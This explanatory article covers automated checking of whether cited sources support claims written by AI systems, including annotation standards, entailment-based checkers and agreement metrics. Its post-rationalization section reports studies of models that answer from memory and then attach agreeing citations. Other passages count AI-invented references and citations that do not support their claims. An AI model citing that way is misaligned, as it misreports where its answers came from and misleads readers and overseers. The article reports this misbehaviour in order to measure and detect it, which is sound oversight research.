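# Automated checking of whether a cited source supports a generated claim

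## What a citation checker is asked to decide

A citation checker is a program that takes a sentence from an AI system's answer and the passage cited for it, and decides whether the passage supports the sentence. Such programs exist because many AI systems now cite sources in their answers. In a common design called retrieval-augmented generation, software fetches passages from the web or a document collection. A language model then writes an answer from these passages and adds numbered citations to its sentences.

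Numbered citations in principle let a reader verify an answer without trusting the model, but a long answer can contain dozens of them, and someone who wanted a quick answer is unlikely to open every page. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) points out that users have to do this checking themselves, and that paid checking costs about $1 per example. People who want to oversee what AI systems write must therefore either sample a few citations or find a way to pick out the ones worth opening.

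### Claim, cited passage and support

A claim is a statement in generated text, usually one sentence or one fact from a sentence, that someone could check against a source. The cited passage is the text that the citation points to. The passage supports the claim if a reader with only the passage would accept that it reports what the claim states. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) sets out an annotation standard called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), under which a statement s is attributable to a source P if a hearer would affirm "According to P, s".

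Suppose a passage reports that a drug lowered blood pressure by 6 mmHg on average in a 12-week trial of 412 adults. (The unit is millimetres of mercury.) An AI system might cite that passage for any of these claims:

- "In a 12-week trial, the drug lowered blood pressure by an average of 6 mmHg." The passage fully supports this.
- "In a 12-week trial, the drug lowered blood pressure and prevented strokes." The passage backs the first half and contains nothing about strokes, so this is partial support.
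- "In a 12-week trial, the drug raised blood pressure." The passage contradicts this.
- "Older adults sleep better when they exercise." The passage has nothing to do with this.

A source can support a claim that is worded differently. Nearly any reader would accept "a trial of about three months in more than 400 people" as a summary of the source's exact figures, though checking it takes a little arithmetic. How much more inference to allow is partly a matter of convention.

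### Existence, relevance, truth and use

A citation can fail because its source does not exist. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that there were 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone. These were especially common in fields that adopted AI quickly and in manuscripts with linguistic signs of AI-assisted writing.

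A checker can confirm that a source exists by looking it up in a catalogue. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares a reference's title, authors, venue, year and identifier with scholarly records. The system labels the reference fake if it finds no record or if a field differs by more than a set tolerance, but it does not test what the paper found.

A citation can point to a real paper that does not support the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) gave open biomedical questions to agents, meaning language models that search and call tools over several steps, and collected 4,863 citations from their answers. Only 0.7% failed to resolve to a real paper. Of those that did resolve, a language model acting as judge rated 15.9% as not supporting the claim, and a judge from a different model family rated 10.6% that way. One answer gave a roughly correct figure for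 the efficacy of a COVID vaccine but cited an eye study that never mentions vaccines. The paper leaves comparison with medical experts to later work, so the true share is uncertain, but both estimates are many times the 0.7% that failed to resolve.

The eye study is an easy case because it is off topic. Relevant sources are harder to judge. Yue and colleagues describe a search engine that answered a question about US petrol prices with a figure of $6.34 a gallon in California. The cited news page was about record petrol prices, but the part they reproduce gives only a national average of $4.865 and no Californian figure. Similarly, the blood-pressure passage is sensible to retrieve for a question about the drug and strokes. It shares the drug's name and most of the medical vocabulary with the stroke claim, but it offers no evidence on strokes.

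Whether a source supports a claim is a separate question from whether the claim is true. The drug may well prevent strokes, and another trial may have shown it, but the cited passage still doesn't support that claim. If the 12-week trial was botched and the drug does nothing, the first claim is still fully supported, because the passage reports a drop of 6 mmHg. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately exclude factuality from their test and leave the quality of the source to a separate evaluation. A reader who wants to know whether a claim is true needs both a passage that supports it and a reason to believe the passage.

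The last distinction is harder to see because it doesn't show in the text. A model may produce a claim from its parametric memory (what it absorbed in training) and then attach a retrieved passage that happens to agree. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They consider a citation faithful only if the document was among those the model retrieved, it supports the statement, and it causally affected the statement. A support check covers only the second condition. In their example, a model names Berlin as the capital of Germany and cites a document that says so. The output is the same whether the model took the answer from the document or from memory.

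To look for the behaviour, Wallat and colleagues took short phrases from the answers of Command R+, a Cohere model trained to write cited answers. They pasted each phrase into a different document and ran the question again. The model now cited that document in 57% of cases if it had previously marked it as relevant but left it uncited, and in 12% of cases if the document was a random one.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller open model and added a control run with nothing planted. Their rates were much lower, at 14.0% and 14.8% on two sets of Wikipedia-based questions, 9.1% on a third, and 2.9% on questions drawn from web text. The control made the biggest difference where the answer already cited the doctored passage for another sentence. The model cited such passages in 79% to 90% of cases with the planted words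 and in 100% without them. For passages that the model had left uncited, the control rate was essentially zero, so the control does not explain the fall from 57%. The two studies used different models, planted phrases and scoring rules, any of which could explain it.

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) traced the internal activity of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on short factual questions. They found that its decision to add a citation relied on shallow cues, such as the same name appearing in both the question and the document. The citing process could run alongside the answering process without depending on it. They distinguish whether a source could support a claim from whether it caused the claim, and argue that checks on the finished text can answer only the first question.

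Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether models drew their claims from the retrieved passages or from memory. They replaced a fact in the passages, usually a date, with a false one and asked the question again. A model that repeated the original value must have answered from memory. On their main question set, six small open models did so for between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims the method could classify. A standard automatic check of support separated these claims from the rest no better than chance.

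Abbas and colleagues attribute the result to the structure of the problem, since a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer, and a support check then passes. That reasoning holds for ordinary answers, where memory and passage coincide, but it fits their own experiment less well. The doctored passages no longer contained the remembered value, so a good support checker should have detected the mismatch. The chance-level result is probably partly due to the checker missing changed dates.

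For a reader who wants to know whether a claim holds up, it may not matter much whether the model actually used the cited passage. A passage that reports a 6 mmHg drop is evidence of the drop, however the model came to write the sentence. Actual use matters more to someone who wants to predict what the model will do next time, since a model writing from memory would have produced "6 mmHg" even if the passage had reported 2 mmHg.

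### The three labels of natural language inference

Many checkers are based on an older task called natural language inference, in which a program labels the relationship between two texts, a premise and a hypothesis. The label is entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the premise rules it out, and neutral otherwise. A program trained on this task is called an entailment model. To use one as a citation checker, a developer supplies the cited passage as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis.

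The labels began as informal judgments by crowd workers. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) collected about 570,000 sentence pairs, mostly by showing workers the caption of a photograph. The workers wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the photograph, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as a true sentence, one about puppies running to catch a stick as possibly true, and one about pets sitting on a couch as false. When other workers labelled a sample of the pairs, they agreed least about neutral, the label for sentences that might be true.

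The labels work well for three of the blood-pressure claims. The accurate claim is entailment, the reversed one is contradiction and the one about sleep is neutral. They work less well for the stroke claim, because entailment requires the whole hypothesis to follow from the text. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020) reproduces early guidelines for the task, which required annotators to answer no if any part of the hypothesis did not follow. The stroke claim is therefore labelled neutral, like the claim about sleep, even though an editor could fix it by deleting three words and would need a new source for the sleep claim.

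Partial support is common. For *PropSegmEnt* (Chen, Buthpitiya and colleagues, 2022), annotators split sentences from news and Wikipedia articles into propositions, single units of meaning, and judged each one against another document on the same subject. The other document supported at least some of the content in 46% of the sentences, and in 74% of those it supported only part. One example compares a sentence about the Andy Warhol Museum "in his hometown, Pittsburgh" with a short biography of Warhol. The sentence as a whole is neutral, though the biography does establish the hometown. Citations presumably match their claims more closely than one news story matches another, so partial support should be less common among them, but an entailment model that reads whole sentences has no label for partial support.

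Label schemes for checking claims differ on this point. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), annotators could choose full, partial or no support, or mark a source as both supporting and refuting the statement. Yue and colleagues use "attributable", "extrapolatory" (the source lacks enough information) and "contradictory", so the stroke claim and the sleep claim get the same label. *AVeriTeC* (2023), a fact-checking dataset, likewise assigns "not enough evidence" to a claim with one supported part and one open part. A checker's measured performance can differ between datasets just because "unsupported" covers different cases in each.

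A smaller problem is that a claim contradicts a passage only if both describe the same event. Bowman and colleagues give the example of "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean", which conflict only if they refer to the same sinking. Similarly, "the drug raised blood pressure" contradicts the passage only if it refers to the same trial. A citation mostly resolves this ambiguity, because it presents the claim as a report of the cited source.

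### Measuring a checker against human labels

Researchers evaluate a checker by comparing its verdicts with human labels, which are the verdicts people gave on the same claims and passages. Most of the usual measures need exactly two classes, so someone has to decide whether a partly supported claim counts as supported or unsupported. The table shows results for a hypothetical checker on two sets of 1,000 citations, and then for a useless checker that passes everything.

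| | Checker, half of citations unsupported | Same checker, 2% unsupported | Passes everything, 2% unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported and flagged | 350 | 14 | 0 |
| Unsupported but passed | 150 | 6 | 20 |
| Supported but flagged | 25 | 49 | 0 |
| Supported and passed | 475 | 931 | 980 |
| Catch rate | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| False alarm rate | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| Accuracy | 82.5% | 94.5% | 98% |
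| Balanced accuracy | 82.5% | 82.5% | 50% |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0 |

The catch rate is the share of unsupported citations that the checker flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of supported citations that it wrongly flags. Both describe the checker itself and are the same in the first two columns. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that match the human label. It rises when unsupported citations become rare, because most verdicts then concern supported ones. In the last column, a program that flags nothing scores 98%. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the catch rate with the share of supported citations that the checker passes, so the same program scores 50%, as it would by guessing.

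F1 combines the catch rate with precision, the share of flags that are right. It equals 2C / (2C + F + M), where C is the number of bad citations caught, F the number of false alarms and M the number missed. The formula leaves out the 931 good citations that the checker correctly passed. F1 also depends on which class the researcher treats as the target. In the second column, it is 0.34 for finding unsupported citations and 0.97 for finding supported ones, so an F1 score is hard to interpret without knowing the target class.

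Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance. It equals (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>), where p<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and p<sub>e</sub> is the agreement that two judges would reach if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. In the first column, p<sub>e</sub> is 50% and the observed agreement is 32.5 points higher, out of a possible 50, so kappa is 0.65. In the second column, the human labels are 98% "supported" and the checker passes 93.7%, so random labelling would produce agreement of about 92%. The observed agreement is only about 2.5 points higher, out of a possible 8 or so, and kappa drops to 0.32.

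The effect can be more extreme in real data. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017), three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials. They agreed 87% of the time on whether a trial was of good or poor quality, and kappa was 0.74, since both answers were common. They agreed almost as often, 84% of the time, on whether a trial had randomised individuals or communities, but kappa was 0.04 because nearly every trial had randomised individuals.

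Kappa is still useful when nearly all citations are supported, because it correctly gives a score of zero to a checker that marks every citation as supported. However, comparing kappas across sets with different proportions of supported citations can be misleading, and a low kappa does not prove that the judges cannot do the task.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* against using kappa to choose a judge, on the grounds that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the right answers are known. With citations, however, the reference is usually another person's opinion. Kappa at least allows a fair comparison of how well a checker agrees with a person and how well two people agree with each other, provided that all of them labelled the same items.

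Collot and colleagues make a stronger case for balanced accuracy. They describe two judges of safety violations, tested on 1,000 examples of which 8.3% were violations. One caught 76% of the violations with a false alarm rate of 15%, and the other caught 57% with a rate of 8%. The second judge scores higher on both accuracy and F1, but the first scores higher on balanced accuracy, 81% to 75%. Collot and colleagues want to compare how often different models misbehave. The catch rate minus the false alarm rate matters for that purpose because the measured difference between two models is the true difference multiplied by this number. The checker in the table would report 11.5% and 18% for two systems whose real rates of unsupported citations were 10% and 20%, shrinking a gap of 10 points to 6.5.

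The two columns have the same balanced accuracy but mean different amounts of work for the person who reads the flagged citations. In the first, that person opens 375 passages and finds 350 bad citations. In the second, they open 63 and find 14. Estimating the workload requires the catch rate, the false alarm rate and a rough idea of how many citations are bad.

Many checkers return a score instead of a verdict, so whoever deploys one has to choose a cut-off, called the operating point. A stricter cut-off catches more bad citations but raises more false alarms. AUROC summarises performance over all possible cut-offs. It is the chance that a randomly chosen supported claim scores higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The mix of good and bad citations does not affect it. But a deployed checker runs at one cut-off, and two checkers with equal AUROC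 can differ a lot at low false alarm rates, where a person reviewing mostly sound citations would need them to work.

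## How trained people judge support

All of these measures treat a person's verdict as the right answer, so it matters how people judge support and how often they agree. The AIS standard of Rashkin and colleagues includes detailed instructions for annotators, and later studies have used its central test.

### The "according to" test

Under the formal definition, passage P supports claim s if a "generic hearer" would affirm "According to P, s" with a chosen level of confidence. In practice, several annotators stand in for this hypothetical hearer, and they differ in knowledge and strictness. Under the guidelines, they apply a journalist's standard and ask whether the source's author would accept the claim as an accurate account. A claim fails if any detail is unsupported. For example, if a passage dates the opening of the New York subway only to 1904, the claim that it opened in "late 1904"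 fails.

Sentences in an answer often make no sense alone, so Rashkin and colleagues apply the test to a paraphrase, called an explicature, that keeps the sentence's meaning but doesn't depend on the surrounding text. It must also be a standalone proposition, meaning a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret knowing only when it was written. "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" qualifies. A passage that dates his death to November 2001 supports that sentence if the sentence was written in 2021, but not if it was written in 2010. "George Harrison was 25 years old" doesn't qualify, because a reader can't tell when he was 25.

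A sentence meets the AIS standard if four conditions hold:

1. The system supplies one or more passages along with the sentence.
2. A reader can interpret the sentence in its context.
3. The paraphrase is a standalone proposition, which rules out questions and commands.
4. A generic hearer would affirm "According to P" followed by the paraphrase, read as of the time of writing.

### The two stages, worked on one sentence

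Annotators don't need to learn these definitions. They answer yes or no to two questions: can they understand everything in the text, and does the source fully support it?

In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, a user asks a system for George Harrison's first solo album. The system answers that it was *Wonderwall Music*, released in November 1968. The user then asks how old Harrison was when it came out, and the system replies, "he was 25 years old".

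At the first stage, the annotator sees the conversation but not the source. "He" must be Harrison and the age must be his age at the release, so the paraphrase is "George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* was released". The annotator answers yes and goes on to the second question. If the system had replied "it was 25", the annotator would have answered no and stopped there.

At the second stage the annotator sees the source, a short biography that says Harrison was born on 25 February 1943 and released his debut solo album in November 1968. It doesn't give his age at the time, but the dates show that he was 25, so the annotator again answers yes.

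The order matters because people who can see the source tend to use it to make sense of a vague sentence, which someone who reads only the answer can't do. Annotators can also flag and skip an item if the text is garbled or the source requires expert knowledge.

### Agreement in the AIS studies

Rashkin and colleagues tried the procedure on two sets of conversations, one set of news summaries and one set of sentences describing tables. For each set, they took 200 outputs from each of three to six models, plus 200 texts written by people. Five annotators from a team of nine full-time staff in Hyderabad, who had no background in linguistics, judged each item. Their training began with a pilot of 50 to 100 items in which they had to justify every rating in writing. The researchers used these justifications to find common errors and revise the guidelines, and later ruled on difficult cases the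 annotators had collected.

The table gives the share of rating pairs that agreed, followed by Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but can handle more than two judges.

| Dataset | Text judged | Understandable? | Supported by the source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| QReCC | Answers in a conversation | 96%, 0.91 | 89%, 0.76 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | Replies in a conversation | 93%, 0.60 | 88%, 0.79 |
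| ToTTo | Descriptions of tables | 95%, 0.84 | 92%, 0.74 |
| CNN/DailyMail | News summaries | 80%, 0.46 | 89%, 0.69 |

Annotators agreed least about the summaries on both questions. The summaries are longer than the other texts and annotators had to read a whole article to judge them, so even late in the project they took about 264 seconds per summary, compared with 73 for a conversational answer. Many summaries also mention "the bill" or "the project" without identifying it, and annotators differed on whether that made them unclear. The alpha of 0.60 for Wizard of Wikipedia is probably less worrying, because nearly all the replies from most of its models were understandable, and having so many identical ratings lowers alpha just as it lowers kappa.

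Two of the researchers also labelled 50 items from each of two datasets and agreed on a verdict for each item. Individual annotators matched the researchers' verdict on support for 86% of the summaries (alpha 0.61) and 78% of the QReCC answers (0.54). They matched it no better than chance on whether a summary was understandable. The researchers tended to be stricter. In one case, the annotators accepted a system's description of a charity founded by John Mayer, but the researchers did not, since the source called the founder only "mayer". People who train together can evidently agree more with each other than with a stricter reader.

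Rashkin and colleagues tried three changes to the task: dropping the first question, using a five-point scale, and judging each sentence separately, which added about a minute per item. None significantly affected accuracy on the 50 summaries with expert labels, though a sample that small could only have revealed a large effect.

### The 2023 audit of search engines

Liu, Zhang and Liang applied the same test to commercial products in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. In February and March 2023 they put 1,450 queries to each of four engines that wrote answers with citations: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. The queries ranged from old Google searches to essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. The judges were 34 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, who had passed a qualification round with personal feedback.

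Liu and colleagues defined two measures, citation recall and citation precision. Citation recall is the share of statements whose citations together fully support them. They expected a source for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic". Citation precision is the share of citations that support their statement. A citation that supports only part of a statement counts towards precision if the citations together support all of it and none does so alone. For example, if a sentence states that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, and cites a separate page for each benefit, both citations count.

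Average recall was 51.5% and average precision was 74.5%. YouChat's recall of 11.1% lowered the average, while the other three engines scored between 58.7% and 68.7%. Precision ranged from 63.6% for YouChat to 89.5% for Bing Chat. The engines with more precise citations got lower ratings for usefulness (correlation −0.96). Liu and colleagues suggest this is because some engines copied sentences from web pages, which made the citations accurate even when the sentences didn't answer the question. Four engines are too few to establish the pattern, and all these figures describe products from early 2023.

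One worker judged each answer, except for a sample of 250 that three workers judged. Pairs of workers agreed 82% of the time on whether a citation supported its statement. That is lower than the 88% to 92% in the AIS studies, perhaps because the workers had less training and had to search whole web pages. The audit does not include an agreement figure corrected for chance. If about three quarters of citations counted as supporting, two workers labelling at random in those proportions would agree about 62% of the time, and kappa, which corrects for this, would be a little over 0.5.

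### Specialists judging claims in their own fields

The AIS annotators could skip sources that were too technical for them. For *ExpertQA*, Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023) instead recruited 484 people with formal training and at least three years of work in one of 32 fields. These specialists wrote questions from their professional lives and then judged AI answers to their own questions, 2,177 in all. They rated whether the evidence supported each sentence completely, partially or not at all. They separately rated whether the sentence was true and whether the source was reliable. They could assume common-sense facts that the evidence left out, and were told to search long documents by keyword instead of reading them through.

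Answers averaged about six sentences, and the specialists took almost 14 minutes on average to judge and correct each one. They found that about 35% of claims in medicine and 31% in law lacked complete support. They did not rate the sources as reliable for about 51% of medical claims. The answers came from Bing Chat and systems built on GPT-4, so these rates also describe older systems.

Only one specialist judged each answer, so the dataset doesn't measure how often two doctors or two lawyers would agree. Malaviya and colleagues checked 60 questions in engineering and 60 in medicine, fields they knew, and agreed with more than 85% of the labels on most properties. However, they seem to have seen the labels before deciding whether they agreed, which would produce a higher figure than labelling blind.

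### Why careful readers disagree

Some disagreements are mistakes, but others come from choices that the instructions leave open. One choice is how much inference to allow. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, a source lists running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, and the claim is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader has to know that these films make up the trilogy and assume that the claim refers to the theatrical versions.

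Background knowledge varies even more between readers. In one *ExpertQA* example, a system generated the claim that calcium carbonate raises the pH of water and cited a passage stating that alkalis do so. The specialist marked the claim as completely supported, a judgment that requires knowing that calcium carbonate is an alkali. An entailment model did not classify the claim as supported.

Vague wording in a claim or its source can lead readers to judge support differently. Suppose an AI system writes that the blood-pressure drug from the earlier example "substantially" lowered blood pressure. The passage reports a drop of 6 mmHg but doesn't indicate whether that is a lot. One reader might accept the claim as a fair description, while another might call it partly supported because the system added "substantially".

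Much of the recorded disagreement between annotators is over whether a source supports a claim fully or only partially. In *SimInter* (2026), a study of simulated users for recommender systems, three people labelled 105 claims. In 32% of pairwise comparisons, one annotator chose "supported" and the other "partially supported". Merging those two labels raised agreement for one pair of annotators to 93.3%, but their kappa was only 0.20 because nearly all the claims then fell into one class.

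Short evidence seems to help. For *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), two people used three grades to judge 70 clinical claims against verbatim quotations, and they agreed on 91.4%, with a kappa of 0.85. The sample contained similar numbers of fully and partially supported claims, which avoids the problem in *SimInter*. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) narrows the judgment in another way. Annotators see a sentence split into smaller claims, pick up to three source sentences as evidence for each, and give a graded support score. They can also tick a box marked "I'm Uncertain".

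Annotators may be fairly reliable at labeling a claim "unsupported" even when they disagree about why. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026), two people gave the same main label to 94.4% of 250 scientific claims. They both considered 215 of the claims short of evidence, but agreed on the type of shortfall for only 54.9% of those.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether disagreement about natural language inference is only noise, in which case collecting more labels would reveal the right answer. They asked about 50 people per pair of sentences to rate on a slider how likely the second sentence was if the first was true. After cleaning, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. For each pair, they fitted a single bell curve and a mixture that could have several peaks to some of the ratings, then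 checked which better predicted ten ratings they had held back. Most pairs had a single peak, but 20% had a substantial second group of opinion, and the extra peaks generally helped to predict the held-back ratings. In one of these pairs, the disagreement was over whether "swatting" something has to be forceful.

In a second experiment, raters disagreed more when they saw more context. The variance of their ratings rose from 0.34 for single words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for full paragraphs. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski note that longer texts are also more tiring to judge, which could explain some of the increase. They deliberately gave raters few instructions, so trained annotators with a rulebook should disagree less often. Jiang and de Marneffe (2022) sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*. Some came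 from uncertainty about what a sentence meant, and others from annotators' biases or the design of the task. Better guidelines can reduce the second kind more easily than the first.

### How disagreement limits a checker's score

Suppose each citation either supports its claim or doesn't, and two annotators independently judge this correctly 90% of the time. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, the same figure as in the search-engine audit. A perfect checker would match either annotator 90% of the time and the majority of three such annotators 97% of the time. So a checker can agree with people more often than they agree with each other without being superhuman. A checker that matched one of these annotators 95% of the time would have to reproduce some of that person's mistakes.

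The effect is much larger when bad citations are rare. If 20 of 1,000 citations are bad and an annotator judges good and bad citations alike with 95% accuracy, the annotator will mark 19 bad ones and 49 good ones as unsupported. A perfect checker flags only the 20 bad ones, so by the annotator's labels it appears to catch 19 out of 68, or 28%. Getting second opinions on the citations marked as unsupported would remove most of this error.

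Real disagreements are often systematic, though. For *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), two people judged 100 claims and agreed on 94 of them when the choice was between supported and not supported (kappa 0.81). One person used "partial" 10 times and the other used it 3 times, while the automatic scorer used it 40 times in its first run, partly because it applied a stricter standard. Such a scorer may match the human labels poorly even if it read every passage correctly.

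One response, which Rashkin and colleagues recommend, is to report results separately for items on which all annotators agree. But *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) notes that inference models tend to do better on those items, so a test that drops the disputed ones will make a checker look more accurate than it is. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski would instead test whether a program can predict the full spread of human verdicts. That requires many labels per item, which is practical for pairs of short sentences but hardly for answers that each take a specialist 14 minutes to label.

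## How entailment models became citation checkers

Careful human judgment is too slow to repeat every time a developer changes a system that cites sources, so developers borrowed an automatic substitute from research on news summaries. Programs that summarise articles often add statements that the articles do not support, and by 2021 researchers had several tools for detecting these errors.

### From sentence pairs to whole documents

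Early attempts to check summaries with entailment models, using the article as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis, failed. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) describes one experiment in which a ready-made model labelled summaries with 52% accuracy, barely above guessing. In another, choosing the summaries with the best entailment scores led to more errors.

Laban and colleagues blame a mismatch in length between news articles, which can run to dozens of sentences, and the pairs of single sentences that entailment models learn from, such as the photo captions and descriptions of Bowman and colleagues. In one of their examples, the last sentence of a three-sentence summary has no basis in the article, but a model given the full article and summary still put the probability of entailment at 0.91.

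Their method, SummaC, splits both texts into sentences and runs the entailment model on every pair. For the same example, with four article sentences, it produces these probabilities of entailment:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Article sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
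| Article sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest in column | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

SummaC keeps the highest number in each column, which is the score of the article sentence that best supports that summary sentence. It then averages the three numbers to score the whole summary at 0.67. Without the sentence that scored 0.04, the average would be 0.985. For checking citations, the bottom row is more useful than the average because it shows which sentence needs attention.

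Taking the maximum increases the risk of a false match. If a model wrongly accepts an unrelated sentence only 1% of the time, and its errors are independent, an unsupported claim compared with 50 sentences has a 39% chance of at least one false match. Laban and colleagues therefore built a second version that uses all the scores in the column. It counts how many scores fall into each of 50 equal ranges and applies weights to the counts. They trained these weights on 10,000 examples from an artificial set of sound and corrupted summaries.

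On six sets of human-labelled summaries, the simple version of SummaC reached an average balanced accuracy of 72.1% and the learned version 74.4%. The best method without an entailment model, which generated questions and compared the answers found in the summary and its source, scored 69.4%. It also processed only 23 documents a minute, compared with more than 430 for SummaC.

Splitting the texts into sentences raised the simple version's balanced accuracy from 56.4% to 70.3% when the model was trained on a general collection of sentence pairs. When the training data also included VitaminC, a set of claims paired with evidence from Wikipedia revisions, the model scored 72.1% on both whole texts and single sentences. Better training data could apparently make up for much of the mismatch. Splitting can also miss support for a claim that merges facts from two source sentences, since neither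 sentence supports the whole claim.

### Larger models and broader training

Researchers had tested most of these tools on one kind of text, and often checked only whether a tool ranked summarisation systems in the same order as people did. Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) argue in *TRUE* that such rankings do little to help someone decide whether to accept a particular text. They pooled 11 datasets of summaries, dialogue, fact-checking claims and paraphrases, converted every human label to consistent or inconsistent, and measured how well 12 methods distinguished consistent texts from inconsistent ones.

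A large entailment model had an average AUROC of 0.815, the simple version of SummaC had 0.814, and a method based on questions and answers had 0.807. No other method in the main comparison exceeded 0.722. Averaging the three leading methods' scores for each item raised the average AUROC to 0.860, so the methods must have made partly different mistakes.

The entailment model was an 11-billion-parameter version of T5, a Google language model, and it processed the whole source at once. All three leading methods did worse on sources longer than about 200 words, but the T5 model still had an AUROC above 0.825 on sources longer than 500 words. Size helped, since a smaller T5 averaged only 0.768 over the datasets.

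Honovich and colleagues also examined 80 items that all three methods got wrong and found that 35 had wrong human labels, compared with 10 in a random sample of 100. Other failures were real but subtle. One source described "philately" as the English version of a French word, and all three methods accepted the claim that it is a French word. Methods that average over parts of a text are especially prone to miss a small error among correct details. Taking the lowest score instead would catch more of these errors but raise more false alarms.

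Citation researchers went on to use a later entailment model, a T5 trained on six datasets of inference, fact verification and paraphrase. It takes a line of text containing the premise and the hypothesis, and outputs "1" for entailment or "0" for anything else. The score is the probability of "1". Because it has only two outputs, the model cannot distinguish a premise that contradicts the hypothesis from one that doesn't address it. Papers often call this model TRUE, after the study.

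AlignScore, which Zha and colleagues released in 2023, relies on broader training instead of a larger model. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) describes how it works. Zha and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a much smaller language model than the 11-billion-parameter T5, on data from seven tasks, including inference, question answering and summarisation. They converted every example into a context, a claim and a label for how well the two align. To check a text, AlignScore splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens (words or parts of words), scores each claim sentence against each chunk, keeps each sentence's best score and averages these scores. SummaC uses the same procedure with shorter pieces of source. AlignScore's longer chunks let it compare a claim with several neighbouring sentences at once.

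Some of the conversions were difficult because many datasets contain only correct answers, and a checker must also be trained on wrong ones. *Text Alignment Is An Efficient Unified Model for Massive NLP Tasks* (2023) describes a similar model trained on 5.9 million examples from 28 datasets. To create examples of unsupported claims, the researchers deleted the right answer from a passage, had a question-answering program answer anyway, and used its wrong answers.

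### AutoAIS, an automatic estimate of the human rating

Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, were among the first to use the T5 model on generated text and its evidence. Their system, RARR, takes text from a language model, searches the web for evidence on each point and edits whatever the evidence contradicts. They used human AIS ratings for the final results but wanted a quicker measure during development, which they called auto-AIS. Later papers write AutoAIS. For a text y and a set of evidence snippets A, it is:

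AutoAIS(y, A) = average over sentences s in y of [ maximum over snippets e in A of NLI(e, s) ]

NLI(e, s) is the T5 model's probability that snippet e entails sentence s. The set A holds at most five snippets, each up to four sentences long. Before scoring, another model rewrites each sentence so that it makes sense on its own, much as the AIS standard replaces "he was 25 years old" with a full paraphrase.

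Gao, Dai and colleagues compared AutoAIS scores with 450 human labels and found a correlation of 0.74. AutoAIS tended to be too lenient, giving some unsupported sentences high scores. People judged 35.4% of sentences in answers to factual questions by Google's PaLM model fully supported before RARR's edits and 43.4% afterwards. The AutoAIS figures were 45.6% and 54.9%, about ten points too high both times, but they showed roughly the right improvement.

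The excess was sometimes larger than ten points. For a rival system based on the LaMDA dialogue model, AutoAIS gave 39.5% before editing, while human raters gave 18.3%. Choosing the best of several snippets probably contributes to AutoAIS's leniency, since each snippet is another chance for a false match. The human raters also followed strict rules. For example, their instructions told them to reject a snippet as support for the claim that a college basketball team won its first national championship in 2017, because the snippet mentioned the win but not the year.

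*Attributed Question Answering* (Bohnet, Tran and colleagues, 2022) tested AutoAIS on a simpler task, in which a system gives a short answer to a question and cites one Wikipedia paragraph. Five trained raters judged each answer to a set of 1,000 questions, and the majority decided whether it was supported. AutoAIS counted an answer as supported if the T5 model's score was at least 0.5. The table shows the share of supported answers for the best system of each type.

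| How the system works | People | AutoAIS |
|---|---|---|
| Finds passages, then answers from them | 65.5% | 66.3% |
| Answers from memory, then finds a passage | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| The same, with keyword search and few training examples | 48.6% | 41.9% |
| Generates both the answer and the address of a page | 46.0% | 41.5% |

This time AutoAIS was too strict with the weaker systems. It still ranked the systems in nearly the same order as people did, with a correlation of 0.96 across all the systems tested. Bohnet and colleagues describe the correlation on individual questions as much lower and more variable, though they give no figure. They recommend AutoAIS for comparing systems during development and warn against relying on single scores.

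### Why totals can agree when single verdicts do not

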